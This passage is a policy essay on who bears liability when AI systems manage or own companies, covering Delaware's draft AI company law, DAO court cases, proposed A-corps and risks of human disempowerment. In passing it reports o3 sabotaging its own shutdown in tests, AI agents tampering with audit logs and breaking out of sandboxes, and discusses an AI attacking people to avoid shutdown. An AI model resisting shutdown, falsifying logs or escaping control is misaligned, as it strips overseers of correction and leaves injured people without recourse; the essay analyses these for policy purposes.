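### The founder, the operator and the developer

Limited liability protects owners from the company's debts, but it doesn't protect anyone from liability for their own negligence. If the founder gave the AI power over safety rules and left nobody to check them, the driver can sue her for that, even if she acted through a company and later withdrew from it in the way Bayern describes.

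An injured person who sued the founder would have to show that she could have foreseen this kind of harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that tort claims about AI depend on how much control the user had over the system and on what its maker could foresee. Foreseeability matters more when the system acts more independently. In the company's first month, the founder would have trouble denying that an AI managing a warehouse unsupervised might hurt somebody. After ten years in which the AI had rewritten its instructions and twice switched to a different model, her lawyer could argue much more convincingly that she could not have foreseen the harm. By then she may also have died or spent the money that could have paid damages.

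The *operator* here is the software firm that turned a general-purpose model into a warehouse manager and keeps it running. It may have known more than anyone else about how the system behaved. Courts have begun to consider claims against firms in this position. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. Discrimination law differs from the law on injuries, but the ruling suggests that a firm can't always avoid responsibility by saying it only supplied the tool.

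The developer that trained the model probably has the most money. The driver's claim against it would rely on *product liability*, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. He could argue that a safer design was available, such as one that blocked changes to safety rules until a human approved them.

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product under product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked at length with a 14-year-old boy before he killed himself. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with his mother in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

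The developer would also argue that it was not at fault for the defect because the operator had changed the model too much. This would be a strong defence if the model was *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. If an AI-owned company ran its own modified copy, there might be no operator or developer that a court would hold liable.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), which tested how AI agents fail, mentions another claim that legal scholars have proposed. Under *unjust enrichment*, a court can take away profits that a developer made unfairly at other people's expense. This claim would do little for the driver. If the developer earned $3,000 from the warehouse's subscription, the court could take only that amount, which wouldn't pay for a week in hospital.

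This leaves the supervisor, the only human who gave the order in person. An employee is liable for his own negligence even when following instructions, so the driver could sue him too, though the supervisor probably has no money either. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, a human who takes the blame for a system over which he had little control.

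### Europe's new rules

The driver would have a better claim against the developer if the warehouse were in Rotterdam and the AI manager were a new product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that anybody was at fault.

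The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. A manufacturer that still controls its system after the sale can also be liable for what the system learns or for failing to provide a safety update.

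A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so an AI-owned company couldn't avoid the directive by writing its own management software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the driver can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If all of these are insolvent or have disappeared, the directive allows governments to set up a compensation scheme but doesn't require them to. It also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, and it exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

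The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. If the AI manager had cheated the packer of wages or the driver of his fee, neither could claim under it. A business that uses an AI system isn't liable under the directive unless it also made, imported or substantially modified the system.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims against businesses that use AI carelessly. If an injured person showed that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

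### Which AI did it?

All these claims depend on the driver finding out who was behind the order. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish an injurer that can't pay from a "disappearing defendant", which nobody catches. The difference affects the remedy. Suppose a firm has $5 million, but victims trace only one accident in four to it. The safety engineer now saves it $18,750 a year under strict liability instead of $75,000, so even this rich firm has no reason to hire him. A court could correct this by ordering four times the damages whenever it caught the firm. But that would be $20 million, more than the firm could pay.

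AI systems can easily disappear before anyone is held liable for the harm they do. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

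The paper distinguishes two things that the law would need to know. The first, *thin identity*, connects what an AI did to a human who can answer for it. In the warehouse case, this means tracing the email through the operator's account to the people behind it. Companies that fear a lawsuit have an obvious reason to cut that trail short. Registers of beneficial owners might help identify those people, if the company has any human owners to register.

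*Thick identity* identifies the AI agent itself, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because even careful people can't foresee or check everything their AI agents do. They compare the AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, the employee would have no reason to stop, even though he could prevent the crime more easily than anyone else.

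A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. The authors imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister won't change her behaviour. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, the blamed twin will gladly confess to everything. Copies of an AI model might be like either pair. Fining the AI manager of one warehouse would achieve little if another copy ran the warehouse next door with the same aims and a separate bank account.

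Experiments offer some evidence about how AI models treat their copies, but it is hard to interpret. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Some models may care less about losing one copy among many, or they may only be sensitive to wording.

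It is also uncertain whether a penalty would change an AI manager's behaviour. The paper argues that any system able to pursue a goal will avoid what gets in its way, and it offers an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. This is fairly weak evidence about a manager that runs a business for years. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, lost track of its own staff handbook, so a similar manager could also lose track of a fine.

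Thin identity matters more to the driver because he needs somebody who can pay for his treatment. A penalty that changed the AI manager's behaviour would protect future drivers.

### Organisations that claimed to have no owner

Courts have already dealt with organisations whose founders hoped that nobody would be answerable for them. Most were decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are blockchain groups whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. Wyoming lets DAOs register as LLCs.

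The bZx protocol let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies. In 2021 its two founders transferred control of it from their company to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, and told the DAO's members that this would protect the business from regulators. The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, sued the DAO in 2022. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered the papers through the help chat on its website and announced them in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method and ruled that the DAO was an association that could be sued. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

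Users who lost money also sued after a hacker tricked a bZx developer with a phishing email in November 2021 and stole about $55 million. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal judge in California allowed a negligence claim against people and firms that held the DAO's voting tokens. He found that, on the facts the users alleged, the token holders could be a *general partnership*, which is two or more people running a business together for profit without registering it as something else. People can form one without intending to, and each partner can be made to pay all of its debts.

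Larger investors were the next to face claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that Lido pools people's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and uses it to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued the DAO and several venture capital firms for selling unregistered securities. The defence argued that the DAO was only software and couldn't be sued, according to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument in November 2024. He also let the claims proceed against three of the firms as possible general partners. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) says that he relied chiefly on the allegation that these firms had "meaningfully participated" in running the DAO.

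Except for the Ooki judgment, these were early rulings in which the judges assumed that the plaintiffs' facts were true and decided only that the cases could continue. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, warns that Samuels' case may still fail. It also says that a DAO can protect its investors by registering as a company.

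Lido's investors were exposed to liability because nobody had registered the DAO. Bayern's founder starts by registering an LLC, so an AI-owned company could avoid that problem. It would also have no voting members whose participation a court could examine. The DAO rulings show that judges look hard for someone to hold responsible, but people were involved in each of those cases.

Tornado Cash came closer to having nobody who could be held liable. It is a program on Ethereum that mixes users' money so that others can't easily trace it. After its developers gave up their control over its main contracts in 2020, nobody could change them or switch them off. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The Treasury relied on a law that lets it block foreigners' property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the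 federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The program's developers had less success in court. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on two more serious charges. Giving up control of the code had not protected the developers. An AI-owned company would have a founder too, and prosecutors would probably start with her as long as she was alive and they could arrest her.

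The company would also be easier to act against than Tornado Cash. A business that runs warehouses needs a bank account, a lease and employees, all in the name of a company that courts recognise, while unchangeable code can run for years without any of these. A judge could freeze the staffing firm's account and have its forklifts sold without learning what controlled the firm. Courts can also reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, so the driver could go after money that the AI had moved up the chain after the accident. This would help him much less if the firm had always rented its forklifts and never kept more than $100,000.

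## Would a special form of company for AI restore accountability or weaken it?

The injured lorry driver may go uncompensated because the staffing firm has only $100,000 and he can't easily trace the AI manager's order to anyone richer. A legislature could address both problems by creating a type of company for AI managers, with its own rules on money, records and owners. Delaware has drafted one, and other places will probably take notice because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

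### The Delaware draft

Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a new form of company called the *Artificial Intelligence Company*, or AIC. An AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, which could be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. Its manager would have to be an AI agent that works "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company could own property, sign contracts, go to court and do any lawful business except banking.

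An AIC is meant to be run by AI but not owned by it. It dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that, so the founder Bayern describes could not simply withdraw from one. If the company loses its AI manager, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the company in the meantime.

The member must put in enough cash at the start and add more whenever the company no longer has *adequate capital*. To have adequate capital, a company must pass five tests:

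1. It can stay in business.
2. It has enough capital for the kind of business it does.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount.
5. It holds at least that minimum in cash or safe short-term securities.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $2 million, the staffing firm could not operate as an AIC with its $100,000. The member also couldn't take out profits if this would leave the company short of capital, which would forbid the kind of withdrawals Carlton allegedly used to drain his taxi companies.

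Many legal claims depend on what a company knew or intended, which courts usually infer from what its people knew and intended. Under the draft, a court would presume that an AIC knows every fact its AI agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. For example, a human manager can claim that he never read the safety manual, but if the manual was in the AI's training data, the company would have to overcome a presumption that it knew packers must not reach into a moving conveyor. How far this goes is unclear, since a language model can derive an enormous number of facts if asked the right question.

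Each AIC would also need a *registered agent*, a firm that accepts legal papers for it. The firm must already do this for more than 50 ordinary businesses and have a Delaware office where a human is generally present during working hours. It would keep contact details for a human representative of the member and instructions for getting a message to the AI. This is a clear improvement on the case of Ooki DAO, where legal papers were delivered through a help chat.

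For now, AICs could exist only in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt businesses from some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would choose the participants, and nobody could appeal its choices. Officials could stop a test and order the company to dissolve.

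An AIC in the sandbox could test its business only with other organisations. Before dealing with an organisation, it would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, when the test will end and where to complain. If an AIC ran the packer's warehouse, the staffing firm would receive this notice but the packer wouldn't, because the draft doesn't require the firm to tell its workers.

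### When the owner would have to pay

Suppose an AIC runs the warehouse directly and the driver wins $5 million from it. The company has $2.2 million in cash, and the minimum is $2 million.

The draft begins with the usual rule that a company's debts are not its owner's debts. It then makes the protection stronger. If the company had adequate capital when the AI acted, a court can't make the member pay solely because the company was his instrument or because of agency law, which can make one person answer for what another does on his behalf. An injured person who wanted to pierce the veil would normally rely on arguments like these. The member is still liable in two cases:

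- He used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The draft defines "wilful" broadly enough to include conduct that he should have known was illegal.
- He caused or allowed the company to do business outside its stated purpose, and knew or should have known this.

He also remains liable for his own carelessness, such as choosing an AI manager that he knew ignored safety rules. But if he chose carefully and the AI wrote the conveyor rule without his knowledge, none of this applies, and the driver would collect $2.2 million and lose the other $2.8 million.

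The driver might recover the rest through the member's duty to add capital. Once the company owes $5 million, it needs assets of more than $7 million to have adequate capital. It has $2.2 million, so the member must add over $4.8 million. Another clause lets any creditor, which now includes the driver, enforce this duty. Read literally, the draft would make the member cover the whole judgment, and limited liability would not protect him.

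A court might not read it that way. The general rule protects a member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The driver's lawyer would answer that the rule covers only debts a member would owe *solely* because he is a member, and that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation. Both readings are reasonable, and legislators should choose between them before anyone gets hurt. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts whether an AIC would give owners the protection they expect. The duty to add capital is a good reason for such doubt, though it may not be her reason.

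Even on the driver's reading, the duty is worth only as much as the member can pay. Only organisations can apply to the sandbox, so the member would never be a human being. An applicant has to prove that it itself has adequate capital, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to keep that capital afterwards. If the member is an LLC that later passes its money to its own owners, the driver would have a strong claim against a company that couldn't pay it.

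### An ordinary company in between

Under the draft, an AIC may not be the member of another AIC. This would prevent the simplest chains and circles of AI-managed companies, but putting an ordinary company in between would probably get around it. For example, one AIC could set up and wholly own a Delaware LLC, which could then become the member of a second AIC. The draft allows a Delaware LLC to be an AIC's member and has no rule about who owns that LLC. A judge could decide that the arrangement defeats the purpose of the ban, but Delaware courts have often upheld transactions that followed one section of company law even when they achieved something another section would have prevented.

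The same gap would let in an AI-owned company. If two LLCs owned each other and had to follow the decisions of a piece of software, either could become the member of an AIC. The AIC would then have the member the law requires but no human owner. It would need a human representative, but that person wouldn't need a stake or a say in the business. The AIC's public filing would name the LLC, but Delaware doesn't publish who owns its LLCs, and the federal government no longer collects this information from American companies.

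The committee could reject such an applicant if it found out. The draft's questions for applicants cover their finances, key personnel and legal record, but not their owners, although the committee may add its own questions. This gap would matter more if AICs became permanent and companies could form them without the committee's approval. Legislators could close it by requiring every AIC's chain of ownership to end in identified human beings who can dismiss the AI manager.

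### The case for the bill

The proposal's main public advocates are Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* essay on companies without humans and founded the legal technology firm Norm Ai. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that software will soon run businesses whether or not the law provides for it. If no American state gives it a legal form, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They say an AIC would give injured people "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", and the trial would give legislators evidence before they wrote permanent rules.

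The argument about evidence is stronger than the one about a defined target. An ordinary LLC with an AI manager is already a defined target, so the AIC adds only the capital, the records and the presumptions about knowledge. A business that wants to escape the courts has no reason to apply for a supervised trial in Delaware, so the trial would mostly attract firms that were willing to obey the law anyway. The state could learn a lot from those firms, but little about the businesses that worry Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez.

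John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that firms would join for the liability shield. The state also has a financial motive, since taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so Delaware would need about 20,000 of them to raise its income from companies by 1%. It may care more about keeping its lead over Texas and Nevada, which are competing hard for its companies, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fasken.

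### The objections

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state wanted to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" that nobody has properly justified, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models.

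Whether Burns is right depends largely on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves blank. Under strict liability, the warehouse's $40,000-a-year safety engineer is worth hiring only if the company has at least $2.67 million to lose. With a $500,000 minimum, the AIC could save money by leaving the conveyor dangerous, as long as the member didn't have to add capital, but with a $3 million minimum it would hire the engineer. A company that writes advertising needs much less, so a single minimum would be too low for some businesses and too high for others.

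Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that the state has no overall plan for the harm AI-run companies could cause and hasn't explained whom it would admit to the trial. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but said he didn't believe a company would do that. The committee would presumably refuse to admit such a company, but banking is the only business the draft excludes.

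An AI manager must document everything it does, so investigators would judge it partly by a log it had written itself, a problem Fasken raises. AI agents have reportedly manipulated records and audit logs in recent security incidents. Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped oversee the drafting, said an attorney would review the logs, but the June text doesn't require this. An attorney couldn't spot a missing entry without something to compare the log with, such as bank statements or records kept by a system the AI can't alter.

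Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, answered worries about rogue agents by saying that a legal sandbox is different from the sealed computing environments the agents had escaped. He compared the legal sandbox to a fire code and the sealed environments to a firewall, and said that nobody scraps the code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is fair, but the legal sandbox relies on the technical controls, because each applicant has to swear that it can shut its AI agent down. Many experienced people would have sworn that the agents in a July cybersecurity test were under control before those agents broke out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

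The most powerful critic has been James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee in Congress. On 26 October he wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, that the AIC could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also suspected *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he demanded that the state hand over documents by 9 November, going back to January 2025 and including its internal AI chat logs.

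Norm Ai's role gives him some grounds for suspicion. The firm leads the partnership developing the framework for companies to use AICs, and it sells AI legal services. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the state paid the firm $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, and the subcommittee that worked on the bill doesn't include Nay. But the state refused to answer WHYY's questions about its agreements with the firm, which made the arrangement look worse than it may be.

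### What could happen in January 2027

As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill, according to Quinn. In late October the state's AI Commission still had questions about it and hadn't sent it to the governor or the legislature. Legislators return in January.

The bill imposes a tax, so it needs three-fifths of each chamber, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting* (2026) gives the new majorities as 30 to 11 in the House and 15 to 6 in the Senate. If the whole minority voted against the bill, six representatives or three senators from the majority could defeat it by doing the same. Burns and Senator Stephanie Hansen, also a Democrat, have already expressed doubts.

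Comer will have less influence by then. Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so he will lose his committee chair in January. Democrats have also promised to investigate AI companies, and one of their committees could take up his questions.

The same legislators will vote on a constitutional amendment to stop companies from voting in Delaware's elections. The small town of Fenwick Island lets LLCs and trusts registered at an address there vote, and they cast nearly a quarter of the votes in 2024. Without the amendment, companies controlled by an AI could vote in a town with rules like these.

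### The A-corp

The *Algorithmic Corporation*, or A-corp, would close the ownership gap in Delaware's draft because identifiable humans would have to own it. LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses, but Arbel and colleagues think the right kind of company would make both AI systems and their users easier to hold responsible.

Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. A contract, loan or sale would bind the company only if it carried the certificate. The manager could pass on narrower permissions, so a purchasing agent might be able to spend $5,000 on boxes but not sell the forklifts. With a public registry of A-corps, a supplier could check the certificate before shipping, and a court could trace it to the human owners.

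This works better for contracts than for accidents. The law can void a contract that lacks a certificate, but it can't undo the driver's broken back. If the AI manager sent its conveyor rule without the certificate, the driver would still have to show where the email came from. Supervisors could learn to ignore uncertified orders, and a law could punish companies that acted on them, but a packer taking orders through a headset has little time to check them.

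Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would make AI systems respond to penalties. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would own both. A manager would therefore give important permissions only to AI systems that shared the manager's goals, because others might waste the company's money or break the law in its name. Managers that chose badly would lose money, and their companies would eventually close. The surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable goals, and would take precautions because a fine would leave them with less to spend on those goals.

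The experiments in *Institutional AI* give this theory some support, because penalties reduced collusion between AI sellers. But competition rewards companies for avoiding losses, and obeying the law is only one way to do that. Suppose an offence earns an A-corp $300,000 and does $1 million of harm, and the authorities catch one offence in ten and impose a fine equal to the harm. The company would pay an average of $100,000 in fines per offence and keep $200,000. The careful companies that survive in the theory would commit this offence unless fines rose or detection improved. Companies that close because they chose the wrong AI may also leave injured people without compensation.

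A form of company designed for AI managers might also speed up the loss of human control that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. The A-corp's main protection against this is its human owner, who has a right to the profits and may be liable for harm she could reasonably have prevented. This protects against ownerless companies like Bayern's, but it helps less against a manager that keeps the owner uninvolved, where the theory of incentives raises a further problem.

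A fine influences an AI manager because the manager wants to keep the company's money for its own goals. A $1 million dividend would take away as much as a $1 million fine, so the same manager has a reason to talk its owner out of the dividend, perhaps with a persuasive plan for another warehouse. If the manager doesn't mind paying dividends because it shares the owner's goals, fines will influence it mainly through the owner, and ordinary liability for owners might be enough. An owner who could withdraw the certificate would have some power over a reluctant manager, as shareholders have over a chief executive. But A-corps that paid out less would grow faster, so competition would favour managers that were good at keeping the money.

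### Property rights for the AI itself

Two of the A-corp's inventors, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had already made a more radical proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argued that the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, and that this would make people safer even if the systems' goals conflicted with ours.

They use game theory. People might switch off or retrain an AI with goals of its own, and the AI might attack them to prevent it. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with people's first and the AI's second:

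| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 otherwise. The AI faces the same choice. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 when they could have had 3. A promise not to switch the AI off wouldn't help much, because people would still gain by breaking it.

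If contracts and property let each side gain from the other's work through trade, peace might be worth 5 to each. Attacking a peaceful partner would still be worth 4, so keeping the peace with one becomes the better choice. Mutual fear could still start a fight, because attacking remains the best response to an attack. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Salib and Goldstein expect many small trades to build this confidence, because neither side risks much in each one.

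These payoffs may change. If the AI stopped needing people, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* warns, peace would be worth 3 again, and attacking would be worth more. Peace could also fail while trade was still profitable, if the AI grew strong enough to expect 6 from an attack instead of 5 from peace. People who expected this would have a reason to attack early, while they could still win. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described the same problem between countries, where a rising power can't credibly promise to be generous later. Property rights would also give AI systems the means to grow stronger.

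Critics of AI ownership such as Mowshowitz would find it hard to accept the proposal, since it would openly create an AI-owned economy. The proposal does have one advantage over a circle of LLCs, because everybody would know who the owner was. A court could seize the AI's property, and the packer could find out who employed her. But that would not make up for humans losing most of the world's assets, and they have little reason to accept the proposal unless AI systems are already so independent and powerful that refusing would be more dangerous.

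### Agent IDs, law-following AI and insurance

Governments could get some of the same benefits without a new type of company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each running copy of an AI system, like an aircraft's registration number. Anyone dealing with the system could look up its safety certifications, its past incidents and whom to contact to shut it down. An ID on the conveyor email would lead the driver to the operator that ran the AI manager. If a shell company had hired the operator, he might still have to find that company's owners. Someone running a downloaded model at home could also leave the ID out, though banks and other essential services could discourage this by refusing to deal with agents that have no ID.

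IDs help after an accident, while *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, aims to prevent the harm. It argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders to break important laws, especially in high-stakes work such as government. The alternative is what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its owner and breaks the law when that serves him. American safety rules generally require someone to cut the power before a worker clears a jammed machine, so a law-following manager would not have sent the email. This design would help less if the belt were slightly too fast, because the law often requires only "reasonable care", and people disagree about what that means.

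A law-following AI could still acquire most of the world's assets, because forming companies, reinvesting profits and buying land are all legal. But it would pay its taxes and hand over a company when a court ordered it to. This obedience would make most other safeguards more effective, provided developers could make it reliable and owners couldn't remove it.

The driver would benefit most from compulsory insurance. Under Delaware's draft, insurance is optional and the company relies on its own capital, which is an expensive way to prepare for a rare accident. With the safety engineer, the warehouse has a $5 million accident about once in 200 years. If cash held in reserve earns five percentage points less than money invested in the business, keeping $5 million ready costs $250,000 a year. Full insurance would cost $25,000 a year if the insurer charged only enough to cover expected claims.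 Even at double that price, insurance would be much cheaper than the reserve, and the driver would receive all his compensation.

The difficulty is finding an insurer. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?*, a French business article, reports that insurers had 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in force across 49 states by mid-2026. If that is roughly right, many AI-run companies would struggle to buy full cover, and a law that required it would keep them from operating until insurers trusted their AI managers. That might be a sensible test for warehouses. Delaware could also apply the insurance requirement to ordinary LLCs with AI managers, without giving their owners any new protection.

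## Could governments still tax, regulate or break up an AI-owned economy?

Delaware can decide who may own an AIC because every company needs a government to register it. An AI-owned company would also need courts and police to protect its property, and officials to let it connect its data centres to the electricity grid. Governments therefore have plenty of ways to act against an AI-owned economy, but they might not want to use them.

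### What a government could do

A government, like a court, could act against the packer's employer without knowing what directed it. It could tax the warehouse, which can't move abroad, or freeze the company's bank account, or dissolve the company. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown. An ownerless company would be unusually easy to nationalise this way, since it has no shareholders to demand compensation or vote against the government. Buying its warehouse at a fair price would achieve little, because the company could spend the money on another one.

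Breaking up an AI-owned group would take more than splitting it into separate companies. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. If a court did the same to an AI-owned group and one AI system went on directing all the new companies, they could coordinate as well as before. The court would also have to put each company under a different manager, and someone would have to check that the managers really were different.

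Medieval England had a similar problem with monasteries. A lord could collect a payment when a landholder died and the heir took over, but a monastery never died. Lawyers called this *mortmain*, or "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I banned further transfers of land to religious houses, but the Crown soon began selling licences for such transfers. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their land. English kings had been able to restrict monasteries' landholding for centuries, but for much of that time they preferred the income from licences.

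Modern governments usually avoid seizing businesses because people stop investing and working hard if they expect to lose what they earn. The essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that this restraint would disappear if AI did all the work. An obedient AI would keep running a factory whoever owned it, so a government at war could take the factory without losing production. The essay assumes the owners are human billionaires. An AI that had been running a company for its own purposes might not obey a new owner, though a government could keep the machines and install different software.

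Veitch (2025) is much more pessimistic. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that autonomous AI is becoming a kind of power that is neither legal nor illegal, because an algorithm is not a legal person and sanctions don't motivate it. This may be true of a program like Tornado Cash, but it is too strong for a company whose bank account and forklifts a court can seize.

Veitch's practical points are better. He takes them from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that large companies cross borders easily while enforcement is split among small agencies with few resources. Many governments are also customers of the companies they are supposed to regulate. Veitch reports that in 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, said the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". A tax office that ran on an AI-controlled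 company's software would find it difficult to freeze that company's bank account.

### Why a government might hold back

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay most of the taxes. They staff the army and the police, where they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. They also write the laws and apply them with some discretion. If AI took over this work and AI-controlled companies paid the taxes, elections could continue, but a government would have much less to lose by neglecting its citizens.

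Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and so pay more tax. If AI does the work, this reason disappears, even if parents still want human teachers. Drago and Laine compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people. They expect humans to control the companies, at least for a while, but a government would depend just as much on the revenue if an AI owned them.

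According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If companies that paid a quarter of all corporate tax moved abroad, the average OECD government would lose about 3% of its revenue. A government that got 75% of its revenue from AI-controlled companies would lose about 19% if companies paying a quarter of that amount left, so it would have a stronger reason to heed their complaints about regulation.

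The government could tax these companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who had already lost their leverage over companies would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They also suggest limiting the assets that AI may own, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a company could make by evading a limit, the harder it would try, and countries that enforced limits might fall behind those that didn't.

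### What happened in the oil states

The comparison with oil is based on the *resource curse*, the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse governments or poorer citizens. Drago and Laine take one example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

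Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They put more hope in Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and now has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so Norway's good management of its windfall is little evidence of how a government that hardly needs its taxpayers would behave.

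Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Comparing countries that have oil with those that don't can mislead, because they also differ in their history and institutions. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic.

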